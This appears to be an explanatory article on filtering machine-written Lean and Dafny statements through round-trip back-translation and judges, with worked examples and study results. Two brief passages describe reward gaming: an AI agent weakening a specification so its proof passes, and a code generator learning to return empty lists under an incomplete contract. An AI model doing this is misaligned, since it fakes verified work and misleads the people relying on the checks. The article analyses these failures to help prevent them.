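# Round-trip consistency as a filter and a reward for machine-written formal statements and specifications

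## Why a statement that passes the proof checker can still be wrong

Formalization is the translation of ordinary language, such as a mathematics problem or a description of what a program should do, into a language with exact rules, so that a computer can check the reasoning. The usual tool for mathematics is a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, and for programs it is a verifier, such as the one built into the programming language Dafny. Language models now do much of the translating. A *formalizer* is a model that turns natural-language text into a formal statement, and its output is *faithful* if it means what the source text means. A *misformalization* is a statement that the proof assistant accepts but that means something different from the source text.

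A *round-trip check* is one way to find misformalizations. A second model, the *back-translator*, translates the formal statement back into English, ideally without having seen the source. A *judge*, which may be a model or a simpler procedure, then compares the translation with the source. The statement enters the dataset, or earns the formalizer a reward in training, only if the two agree. An alternative is a *direct judge*, a model that reads the source and the formal statement side by side and decides whether they match.

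This matters in late 2026 because so many results now come with machine-checked proofs. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In software, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's reference library, written in about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

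### What Lean checks

Here is a short Lean theorem, adapted from an example in the Xena post:

```
import Mathlib

theorem fermat_last (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 3) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The theorem takes four natural numbers and one assumption, labelled `hn`, that n is at least 3. The conclusion follows the colon. The proof would normally follow `by`, but here `sorry` takes its place. Mathlib's manual describes `sorry` as a temporary placeholder for an incomplete proof. Lean prints a warning and continues. According to the Lean reference, the axiom behind `sorry` can prove anything, so using it gives no evidence that the theorem is true. Datasets of formal statements commonly use `sorry` in this way and leave the proofs for a later step.

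The file has passed a *compile check*, which means Lean has parsed the statement, found every symbol in it and confirmed that the types fit together. The check does not use the English sentence that the theorem is meant to formalize.

This theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because the formalizer left out the assumption that the numbers are positive. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 give a counterexample. The name `fermat_last` can also make the round-trip check unreliable. A back-translator that recognizes the name may write out the real theorem from memory, and its English will then match the source whatever the formula means. Source wording that passes through the formal output in this way is called a *leak*.

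A complete proof is a stronger test than a compile check. Nobody can prove the false Fermat statement, so requiring proofs would eventually expose it. But a misformalization can also be true. Suppose a school problem says that girls lining up in rows of eight leave seven over, and asks how many are left over in rows of four. The answer is 3, and a faithful Lean version assumes `n % 8 = 7` and concludes `n % 4 = 3`, where `%` gives the remainder. Swapping the 8 and the 4 produces a theorem that assumes `n % 4 = 7`, which is impossible because a remainder on division by 4 is at most 3. Since no number satisfies the assumption, the theorem is *vacuously* true, and Lean will accept a full proof of it without a warning.

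Anyone fluent in Lean would spot both mistakes in seconds, but research mathematics is harder to read. Xena cites a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups that the company Axiom's system proved depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the sporadic groups. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that a proof of it exists. This argument is reasonable for a famous theorem with intricate definitions, where a slip would probably make the statement unprovable, but it is much weaker for a short exercise, as the swapped remainders show.

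Sometimes the formal statement is correct but belongs to a different theorem. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who read only "checked in Lean" would wrongly think the main result had been checked.

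*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the first, someone has already written a faithful formal statement and the machine only has to find a proof, so compilation is the right test of success. In the second, the machine translates the text itself, including definitions and theorems, and compilation doesn't show whether the translation is faithful. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no algorithm can solve. So no automatic test of faithfulness can be perfect. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, so the error rate on clearly worded competition problems has to be measured.

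### What Dafny checks, and the sorting example

A Dafny program carries its specification with it, in a *contract* at the head of each method:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The `requires` line is the *precondition*, here that the input list `s` has at least one item. According to the Dafny reference manual, the verifier checks the precondition wherever other code calls the method, and the method's body may rely on it. The `ensures` line is the *postcondition*, which must hold when the method finishes. Here, the result `r` must be in increasing order, meaning that no earlier item exceeds a later one.

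The body throws the input away and returns an empty list. Dafny verifies it. An empty list has no two items in the wrong order, so the postcondition holds, and the proof is sound. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, use this sorting example to explain what verification leaves uncovered. The person who asked for a sorting program wanted the same items back in a new order, and the contract omits the first half of that wish. One more line repairs it:

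```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

A multiset records which items occur and how often, regardless of order. With this line in place, the empty list fails because the precondition guarantees that `s` is not empty.

Dafny's defaults make such gaps easy to overlook. A method with no `ensures` clause gets the implicit clause `ensures true`, which any result satisfies. Where the language permits a method without a body, Dafny assumes the postcondition without proof, much as Lean does with `sorry`.

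A contract can also describe the wrong behavior exactly. Amster and colleagues give the example of a method that should remove the first element of an array. Its postcondition equates the result with the slice `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which drops the last element instead, and the contract verifies against a body that does the same. Their benchmark contains 182 defective pairs of requirement and Dafny contract, made by altering the English, the contract, or the contract together with the program. A deliberately altered copy of a program or specification is called a *mutant*. All 182 pairs pass verification because the benchmark required it, so the figure does not measure how often faulty contracts verify in practice. It does show that ordinary textbook programs leave plenty of room for faults that a verifier cannot detect.

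An AI system that writes both a program's specification and its proof can make the proof easier by weakening the specification. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) notes that acceptance by Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, does not by itself establish that the agent preserved the intended claim. In that project the agent therefore received fixed top-level contracts and wrote only the internal specifications beneath them. Similarly, in the Signal proofs, Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, verifies the 6.5 million lines that the agents generated, but the correctness of about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine-code semantics has to be established another way.

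### Why machines write the training pairs

People have formalized mathematics by hand for decades, but the work is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Writing a statement takes far less time than writing its proof, but a training set needs many thousands of statements, each matched to its English source. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found almost no such pairs. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, one of the largest collections of formal mathematics, was only 180 megabytes in total, and its files seldom contain an English version of each theorem.

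Developers use models to write pairs of informal and formal statements, then train three kinds of system on them. A formalizer learns from both halves of the pair. A theorem prover needs only the formal statements, which it tries to prove. A generator of verified code uses a requirement and its contract, and the result of verifying the code can serve as the reward.

The harm a wrong statement does depends on what kind of system is trained with it. Wu and colleagues had Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, translate 3,908 competition problems into Isabelle, and 3,363 of the results (86%) were syntactically correct. A theorem prover then searched for proofs of these statements, trained on the proofs it found, and searched again. It proved 782 of them in the first round and 1,011 in the second. Its success rate on miniF2F, a separate benchmark of competition problems, rose from 29.9% to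 35.2%, even though the hand check below suggests that most of the statements were poor translations. The prover can learn from the steps of a valid proof even if the theorem is a mistranslation. But a formalizer trained on the same problems and translations would learn to mistranslate, and a code generator rewarded under the incomplete sorting contract could learn to return empty lists.

### The two directions of translation

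For the hand check, Wu and colleagues inspected Codex's translations of 150 problems from the same three subjects: algebra, intermediate algebra and number theory. They counted 38 as perfect, or 25.3%. Failure to match an informal idea to the right formal definition affected 46 translations, and missing or inconsistent assumptions affected 26. Only 20 had a syntax or type error, the kind of fault that a compile check is built to catch. (One translation could fail in several ways.)

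An Isabelle expert also picked 38 formal theorems, lemmas and definitions for Codex to translate into English, a task called informalization. Codex produced 36 reasonably coherent statements, of which 29 were more or less correct. That is 76% of the 38, about three times the success rate for formalizing. The round trip is based on this difference. If the back-translator makes far fewer mistakes than the formalizer, a disagreement between the two English texts will usually come from an error in the formalization.

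The comparison somewhat overstates the back-translator's accuracy. The 38 statements came from more advanced mathematics than the 150 competition problems, and they were marked differently. For informalization, Wu and colleagues assumed a human reader who would supply obvious context and correct small slips. They passed a translation that placed two points in the same connected component of the plane, which is trivially true, when the theorem concerned the plane with a curve removed. A mathematician would make that correction without noticing, but the same leniency is risky in a filter, because a missing condition may be a slip by the back-translator or may be the error the check is meant to find. Wu and colleagues did count it as a major error when Codex left the assumption of identical distributions out of the Central Limit Theorem.

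Even if the 76% figure is accurate, the back-translator would garble about 24 of every 100 faithful statements a formalizer produces. A strict judge would reject those 24 along with the statements that are actually wrong.

### Counting the errors

A check can accept a wrong statement or reject a good one, and a single accuracy figure combines the two errors. The table gives invented counts for a check applied to 1,000 statements that compile.

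| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faithful | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Unfaithful | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted statements that are faithful, here 400 of 450, or 89%. The other 11% are the errors left in the dataset. *Recall* is the share of faithful statements that the check accepts, here 400 of 500, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of unfaithful statements that the check rejects, here 450 of 500, or 90%.

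Somebody building a dataset cares most about precision, and precision depends on the formalizer as well as on the check. Write p for the share of statements that are faithful before filtering, r for recall and s for specificity. Then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − s)).

In the table, p is one half. If a weaker formalizer produces only 200 faithful statements in 1,000, and the check's recall and specificity stay the same, the check accepts 160 faithful statements and 80 unfaithful ones. Precision drops to 67%, so a third of the finished dataset is wrong.

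The Codex figures give a rough estimate of precision for a pipeline whose only filter is the compile check. If about 25% of translations are perfect, 86% compile, and every perfect one compiles, then about 29% of those that compile are perfect. The true precision may be somewhat higher, since "perfect" is a strict standard and some source problems were incomplete or unclear.

Amster and colleagues call recall "confirmed recall" and specificity "disputed recall", and their headline score, macro recall, is the average of the two. Their Dafny test set has 180 faithful contracts and 182 unfaithful ones, so a precision figure computed on it would apply only to a formalizer that is right about half the time.

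## Building the filter step by step

Most pipelines built around a round-trip check follow the same order:

1. The formalizer writes one or more candidate statements for each source text.
2. The compile check removes candidates that are not well-formed.
3. The back-translator turns each remaining candidate into English.
4. The judge compares that English with the source.
5. The pipeline keeps the pairs that agree. It discards the others or passes them to a person for correction.
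6. The developer retrains the formalizer on kept or corrected pairs and starts again.

### The pipeline behind Lean Workbook

*Lean Workbook* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied this procedure to problems from Art of Problem Solving, a web forum for competition mathematics. A post may contain several problems, a partial solution and conversation, so a general chat model, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, first extracted the problems along with their answers and topic tags. The same model then removed ill-defined problems, such as those with an undefined variable or more than one goal. Some kinds of problem are unsuitable for formalization, so the team kept only problems with one of eight tags, including inequalities, number theory and polynomials.

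Ying and colleagues used one model, InternLM-Math-Plus-20B, as both formalizer and back-translator. Its training data already included Lean, and they fine-tuned it in both directions on pairs from miniF2F and ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises. Many exercises require finding a value, but a Lean theorem has to state a claim, so the team extended the English text of those exercises with "Show that it is" and the answer.

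Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat also judged whether two problems were the same or different. It was prompted to consider each statement in both problems, call the problems different if any statement differed, and point out any differences.

| Stage | Problems left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extracted from the forum | 1,088,678 | |
| Well-defined, according to Qwen | 458,692 | 42% |
| In the chosen topics | 327,870 | 71% |
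| Formal statement compiles | 205,079 | 63% |
| Judge answers "same" | 57,231 | 28% |

The compile check took about an hour on a 32-core processor. The comparison removed far more statements than the compile check did, rejecting 72% of those that Lean had accepted. Ying and colleagues checked a small sample by hand and estimated the accuracy of the final 57,231 statements at 93.5%.

Between rounds, three Lean users who had won prizes in a national mathematical olympiad studied the rejected statements. In the first three rounds, the errors followed obvious patterns. For example, the model wrote chained inequalities such as `a >= b >= c`, which must be written in Lean as two inequalities joined by "and". The experts corrected examples of each pattern, and the team retrained the model with them. When clear patterns became hard to find, the experts sampled statements by topic and recorded what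 share of the accepted ones were correct. They stopped after six rounds, when that share had almost reached 95% and they had added 341 problems to the training data.

So during these rounds the model learned from human corrections, not from the pairs the judge had accepted. Ying and colleagues trained it on those pairs only afterwards, then ran the pipeline again.

| Model | Statements that compile | Judge answers "same" | Share accepted |
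|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First round | 136,670 | 37,122 | 27% |
| After the human corrections | 205,079 | 57,231 | 28% |
| After training on the accepted pairs | 228,928 | 82,893 | 36% |

The human corrections helped mainly by making more statements compile, since the judge accepted nearly the same share of them as before. Training on the accepted pairs raised that share by eight percentage points. But people who inspected the larger dataset, released as Lean Workbook Plus, found more mistakes in number theory, especially in problems about primes and maximum or minimum values. A rising acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that the formalizer is improving. The extra training may also have changed the back-translations, because the same model writes them.

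### Starting from formal libraries instead

"Back-translation" also refers to a different technique without a filter. In *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization*, Jiang, Li and Jamnik (2023) used GPT-4 to translate existing human-written formal mathematics into English, covering 244,238 Isabelle statements and 88,536 Lean statements. They then trained a formalizer to translate in the opposite direction. The resulting dataset, MMA, includes every pair because the pipeline never compares the English with anything.

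The errors in such a dataset are in the English. One Isabelle lemma uses a type called `eint`, which extends the integers with positive infinity only. GPT-4 called its elements "extended integers", a term that usually covers negative infinity too. The formula is still sound, but its description is slightly wrong. In Lean Workbook, by contrast, people wrote the problems and a machine wrote the formulas, so the filter has to find mistakes in the formulas.

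The base model, LLaMA-33B, produced no usable statements on miniF2F or ProofNet, but after training on MMA, 16–18% of its outputs needed little or no correction. The weakness of this approach is its subject matter. Ying and colleagues point out that formal libraries contain mostly general theorems and few competition problems.

Both techniques rely on translation into English, which Jiang and colleagues explain is easier than translation into formal language because a formal statement has to spell everything out. A textbook author can write that the "two roots" of x² − 3x + 2 = 0 add up to 3, but the formal version must also specify that the roots are different. Translating into formal language therefore often requires adding information that the English leaves unstated. They cite a test in which Codex translated 62.3% of 371 university-level problems correctly into English and 13.4% correctly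 into formal language. Unlike the figures from Wu and colleagues, these compare the two directions on the same problems.

A developer can also use a rule-based back-translator, which maps each formal construction to a fixed English phrase and so cannot invent content. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) proposes this as a complement to formalization by language models, but it treats fluent output as an unsolved problem. Jiang and colleagues say that such tools are hard to design and differ a lot between formal languages.

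### An example with a missing assumption

The comparison step allows the most choice, and one small example shows how the options differ. Suppose the source text is: "Let x and y be positive real numbers with xy = 1. Prove that x + y ≥ 2." The formalizer forgets that the numbers are positive:

```
theorem example_1 (x y : ℝ) (h : x * y = 1) :
    x + y ≥ 2 := by
  sorry
```

The statement compiles but is false, since x = y = −1 satisfies the assumption and gives a sum of −2. An accurate back-translation differs from the original English by one word: "Let x and y be real numbers with xy = 1. Prove that x + y ≥ 2."

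### A yes/no verdict

In the simplest comparison, used in Lean Workbook, a language model receives both texts and outputs "same" or "different". This requires one short model call per statement, on top of the back-translation. In the example, a model that follows the prompt will output "different" because "positive" is missing.

In practice, much larger omissions get through. Several were reported in the chat thread where Ying (2024) announced *Lean Workbook* to other Lean users. One problem was to prove that cos x = sin(π/2 − x) and that sin x ≤ x for all x ≥ 0, but its formal statement contained only the first claim. Another was to find the maximum of an expression, but its formal statement required only a proof that the expression never exceeds 7/18, which would also be true if the maximum were smaller.

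A third statement included an assumption, xyz = 1, that did not appear in the English. It happened to do little harm. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out that multiplying x, y and z by the same number does not affect whether the inequality holds, so if none of them is zero, they can be rescaled until their product is 1. The development team replied that the mismatch could have come from the formalizer or from the earlier extraction of the problem from the forum. A round-trip check cannot catch extraction errors because it compares the back-translation with the extracted text, not the original post.

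The released dataset contains the problem, the answer, the formal statement and any proof, but not the back-translation. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the back-translator filled in a missing claim or the judge overlooked its absence, so anyone building a filter should store the back-translations.

A yes/no verdict also has no setting to adjust. To make it stricter, the developer has to change the prompt or the model, or ask several times and require agreement.

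### Embedding similarity

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, use embeddings to define agreement. If u is the embedding of the source and v the embedding of the back-translation, the formal statement is τ-semantically consistent with the source when

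Sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ≥ τ.

Here u · v is the dot product and ‖u‖ is the length of u. This is *cosine similarity*, which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Li and colleagues compute the embeddings with BERT, a small language model, so the comparison takes very little compute. The developer can make the filter stricter by raising τ.

In the missing-assumption example, cosine similarity is likely to fail because the wrong back-translation repeats the source almost word for word. A faithful formal statement might translate back to "Given two reals greater than zero whose product is one, show that their sum is at least two", which shares far fewer words with the source. If the wrong text gets the higher score, no value of τ can keep the faithful statement and reject the wrong one.

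*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between two long sentences about research grants that differed only in that one had "may very well be" where the other had "may be". Negating one of them *raised* the similarity to 0.98.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) explains the pattern. People usually negate a sentence or change a quantity by adding or swapping a word, whereas a faithful restatement replaces many words. On one set of 16 examples, cosine similarity had an AUC of 0, which means that every bad example scored higher than every good one. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen good example scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The study attributes the result to word overlap in the test data and argues that it does not show that embeddings fail to capture negation. But this distinction is little help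 when building a filter, because back-translations can easily have the same pattern of overlap.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings may miss a small change in notation that alters the whole meaning. Their task was also easier than filtering, because they only picked the highest-scoring of ten candidates for each problem and did not have to decide whether it was good enough. With GPT-4 on 400 competition problems, the pick was correct 39.5% of the time, against 37.5% when GPT-4 ranked the candidates itself. A method that ignores the back-translation, and instead groups candidates that an automated prover can show to be equivalent and favors the largest group, was correct 42.0% of the time. Combining its score with the similarity score added another 3.3 points, so similarity contributes some information of its own.

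### Clause-by-clause coverage

Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, translate English descriptions of Java methods into assertions, conditions that a program can test as it runs. In their tool, Monty, the judge checks whether each clause of the source appears in the back-translation, and vice versa. It then gives a score between −1 and 1, which is negative if the texts conflict, 0 if the judge could not establish a match, and 1 if they match fully. Monty averages eight scores and accepts the candidate if the average is at least 0.6. Each candidate therefore takes nine model calls, including the back-translation.

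The source in the example has four clauses: x and y are real, they are positive, their product is 1, and their sum is at least 2. The back-translation leaves out only the second and adds nothing, so the developer can tell that the formalizer dropped a condition and added none. Under Monty's scoring guide, a text that leaves out a significant component scores about 0.5, so the candidate would narrowly fail. However, the guide also instructs the judge to ignore fine-grained details, and a judge that treated positivity as a detail could pass the candidate.

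One candidate that Liu and colleagues describe failed by a similar margin, with a score of 0.525. The English source stated that if an index is valid, the list will hold the new element at that index after the insertion. An index equal to the length of the list is valid, because it adds the element at the end, but the candidate only covered indices below the length. Another candidate scored a perfect 1.0 even though it crashes when the inserted element is null (Java's marker for a missing object). Its back-translation said that the element at the index "equals the inserted element", which matched the source. The mistake involved how Java tests equality and did not show in the English. Monty found it by running the assertion on generated inputs.

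Asking whether the back-translation and the source were equivalent gave an AUC of 0.610 on all the candidates from their datasets. Clause-by-clause scoring raised it only to 0.618. Most of the improvement came from adding worked examples and information about the code, such as the method's documentation, which brought it to 0.659.

Even the best version of the filter only weakly separates correct candidates from incorrect ones. Its threshold of 0.6 was chosen to keep almost all correct candidates, so it also removes few errors. On the main dataset of 416 tasks, with GPT-oss, it kept 99.2% of the correct candidates, and 88.1% of the candidates it kept were correct. Without the filter, the model's first candidate was correct 85.3% of the time.

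### Formalizing a second time

A developer can avoid judging English altogether by formalizing the back-translation and comparing the two formulas. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, do this for Texas traffic and wildlife law. They give both formulas to Z3, a solver that searches for a situation in which one is true and the other false. If no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent. The method needs one more translation than the others, and each Z3 query took less than a second. Preparation takes more work because both formalizations have to use the same vocabulary. The team first drew up a fixed list of close to 200 predicates, such as whether a vehicle is on a roadway at a given time.

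This comparison does not detect the missing assumption. The accurate back-translation does not mention positive numbers, so the second formalization omits them too. The two formulas then match, and the solver finds no difference. Because the comparison does not use the original text, the more accurate the last two translations are, the more certain the error is to pass. The check would catch it only if the second formalizer recognized a familiar inequality and put the assumption back, in which case Z3 could return x = y = −1 as a case where the formulas differ. Amrollahi and colleagues list this problem among their limitations.

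The result still carries some information, probably because a rule that is hard to translate once is hard to translate every time. On the first pass, between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules came back equivalent, depending on the area of law and on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did the translating. As a separate test, the team had a small language-inference model compare each back-translation with the original rule. It labeled the two texts contradictory or unrelated for 15.1% of the rules that passed the solver check and 24.1% of those that failed. (The team also repaired failing rules and tried again, which raised the pass rates.)

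For mathematics, the solver needs a stricter test, because any two true theorems are logically equivalent: both are always true. Suppose the source says that positive numbers x and y with x + y = 2 satisfy xy ≤ 1, and the formal statement leaves out "positive". The formal statement is also true, so a solver comparing whole theorems would report no difference. Li and colleagues instead require the two statements to have equivalent assumptions and equivalent conclusions. The solver can then detect the missing assumption, because x = 3 and y = −1 satisfy the assumptions of the formal statement but not those of the source.

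Solvers can also fail to prove that matching statements are equivalent. Li and colleagues found that Isabelle could not prove the equivalence of two versions of "2 divides 4ⁿ" that differed only in the spaces around a symbol. Isabelle had not inferred that the 4 in each version was the same type of number.

### Why agreement is evidence and not proof

A wrong statement can pass any of the comparisons between English texts if a second mistake hides the first. As with the faulty Fermat theorem, a back-translator that recognized the inequality in the example might restore the missing "positive" from memory.

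Lean Workbook contains a more natural version of this trap. The formalizer often wrote the cube root of abc as `(a*b*c)^(1/3)`. Lean evaluates 1/3 here as whole-number division, which gives 0, so the whole expression equals 1. Most readers would still call it a cube root, and a back-translator can easily do the same. After six rounds of corrections, the formalizer handled this pattern correctly only about half the time.

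A simple formula separates the two ways in which an unfaithful statement can survive. Let b be the chance that its back-translation is accurate, m the chance that the judge misses the error in an accurate back-translation, and c the chance that the judge accepts an inaccurate one. With s for specificity, as before,

1 − s = bm + (1 − b)c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0.9, m is 0.1 and c is 0.3. Then 12% of the unfaithful statements pass, and the judge's oversights account for three quarters of them. A perfect back-translator would only lower that to 10%, so this developer should work on the judge first.

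The opposite error, rejecting a faithful statement, often starts with the back-translation. Amrollahi and colleagues found that when a legal rule suspended an obligation under some condition, the back-translator tended to restate the exception as a positive rule, so the second formalization meant the opposite of the first. A back-translation with the right meaning can also mislead a judge through its wording. The back-translations of legal rules repeated predicate names and were wordier than the statutes, and the language-inference model often treated the extra words as extra requirements.

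A small human check suggests that these rejections can include more faithful formalizations than faulty ones. One author, who did not know the solver's verdicts, compared 25 of Claude's formalizations with the original rules. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor faults. The sample is too small to give reliable rates.

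## Does translating back beat asking a model directly?

A round-trip check needs one more model call than a direct judge. The extra call is worthwhile only if it removes more errors than it adds.

Amster and colleagues argue that a direct judge is biased by having seen the request. After reading "sort a list", a model tends to read sorting into the incomplete contract from the earlier example, and telling it not to may not work. A back-translator avoids this because it never sees the request and must work from the contract alone.

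Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *FormalRx* that a back-translation can hide an error in the formula, as with the cube roots in Lean Workbook. A back-translation can also make a faithful statement look wrong. A direct judge avoids both problems because it reads the formula itself.

Two experiments have compared the methods against labelled statements, and they reached opposite results.

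### The claimcheck experiment

Amster and colleagues tested their round-trip tool, claimcheck, on 3,234 pairs, each with an English requirement and a formal statement. The 362 Dafny pairs come from CloverBench, a set of textbook programs. The other pairs use theorem statements in Lean (1,296), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656) from PutnamBench, which formalizes problems from the Putnam undergraduate mathematics competition.

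The team created the unfaithful pairs by editing originals. For Lean, they negated a theorem, weakened "for all" to "there exists", changed a number, or loosened or tightened an inequality. If every faithful pair is an untouched original and every unfaithful pair is an edited copy, a judge can score well by spotting signs of editing, without checking whether the two texts mean the same thing.

To prevent this, the team added 1,029 *controls*, formal statements rewritten without changing their meaning and still labelled faithful. Some controls replace a claim P with "true and P" or "not not P". A Dafny control might merge two `ensures` clauses into one. More than half of the 1,854 faithful pairs are controls, so a judge that rejects whatever looks edited does badly. The team used Dafny and Lean to prove that each control in those languages is equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq,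 the team used only rewrites that are valid for every proposition.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the back-translations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. The back-translation prompt included an instruction to ignore structure that carries no meaning, such as a double negation, and the judge's prompt listed harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch. Sonnet 4.6 also served as the direct judge, once with a bare yes/no question and once with the same list. The version with the list is the fairer comparison, since any advantage over the bare question might come only from the list.

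| Macro recall (%) | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judge with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Round trip, judge also sees the formula | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Round trip | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

In all four languages, the round trip beats the bare direct judge by 8.2 to 9.8 points and the direct judge with the list by 4.2 to 6.0. The list alone therefore accounts for between two fifths and just over half of the improvement over the bare judge, and it requires only a longer prompt.

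### Which errors the round trip removes

Macro recall averages recall and specificity, which changed differently. The table below lists them separately for Lean and Dafny. Its last column gives precision, calculated with the earlier formula and assuming that half of the candidates are faithful.

| | Recall | Specificity | Errors among accepted statements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lean, direct judge with the list | 70.5% | 95.9% | 5.5% |
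| Lean, round trip | 87.4% | 88.4% | 11.7% |
| Dafny, direct judge with the list | 85.6% | 92.3% | 8.3% |
| Dafny, round trip | 91.7% | 94.5% | 5.7% |

For Dafny, the round trip is better on every measure. For Lean, it keeps many more of the faithful statements but leaves twice the share of errors in the dataset. A developer with enough Lean candidates to discard some good ones would do better with the direct judge and the list. Macro recall doesn't show this difference because it gives the two kinds of error equal weight.

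Specificity may have dropped on Lean because about half of the unfaithful Lean pairs differ from the original by a changed number or inequality, a small edit that a back-translator can easily miss. In Isabelle and Rocq, where specificity fell by at most 3.3 points, 92% and 83% of the unfaithful pairs, respectively, are plain negations, which Amster and colleagues call the easiest defect in the benchmark to catch.

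These results don't fit well with the argument for the round trip. If reading the requirement biases a direct judge toward agreement, the judge should err mostly by accepting wrong statements. But with the list, Sonnet erred mostly by rejecting faithful statements, including untouched originals. The round trip helped mostly by accepting more of these faithful statements.

An ablation, a test that changes one part of the method, supports the argument better. When the back-translator also saw the requirement, specificity fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while recall held steady or rose. The back-translator evidently began to describe what the author wanted instead of what the formula meant. Macro recall, the average of recall and specificity, fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points, but the additional errors were incorrect formulas that passed the filter and would end up in a dataset.

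By contrast, showing the judge the formula as well as the back-translation lowered recall by 9.9 to 12.0 points in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, and by 2.8 in Dafny. Specificity rose slightly in the three theorem languages, but not enough to offset the loss in recall. Sonnet seems to reject some formulas because their structure is unfamiliar, and a plain English description hides that structure.

The team then removed the back-translation from this version, leaving a single call with the judge's full prompt and answer format. Macro recall dropped by another 2.8 to 6.0 points and, in every language, ended below that of the direct judge with the list. So the gain doesn't come from the more elaborate prompt.

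The list might also have revealed answers, since it names some of the rewrites used to generate the controls. Removing several of these rewrites from both prompts changed macro recall by at most 0.8 points.

### A stronger judge needs less help

Amster and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other judges, keeping Haiku 4.5 as the back-translator. These runs used the version in which the judge also sees the formula. The Lean results, with Sonnet's for comparison, were:

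| Judge | Direct | Direct with the list | Round trip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 54.7 | 55.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4 | 72.8 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 |

DeepSeek on its own scored little better than the 50 expected from guessing, and back-translation added 27.5 points. Gemini gained 0.6 points on Lean, and in all four languages its round-trip score was within one point of its score when judging directly with the list. In effect, back-translation handles some of the interpretation for a judge that struggles with formal language.

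Replacing Sonnet with Gemini as a direct judge improved the Lean score more than adding a round trip to Sonnet did, so a developer who can choose the judge should try switching judges first. Hiding the formula raised Sonnet's score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, but the sweep doesn't show whether it would also help Gemini.

### The opposite result from Mathesis

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, tested three checks on hand-labelled Lean versions of problems from the Gaokao, China's national college entrance exam. The round trip followed Lean Workbook's design. They used DeepSeek-V3, a much older model than those in the claimcheck experiment, for every role.

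The main score was F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The last column of the table can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Check | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unfaithful statements accepted per 100 faithful ones tested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 | 37 |
| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 | 4 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 | 6 |

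The round trip let very few errors through but discarded half of the faithful statements. The direct judge kept all the faithful statements, along with many wrong ones.

LeanScorer, which Yu and colleagues propose, is a direct judge that checks a problem in parts. A model first lists the problem's conditions and conclusions as mathematical formulas, using only the English. A model then compares each item with the Lean statement and grades it a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major inconsistency. It also looks for missing or implicit conditions. In the prompt's worked example, a shift in a sequence's indexing is a minor inconsistency, and a conclusion of s ≤ t instead of s < t is a major one.

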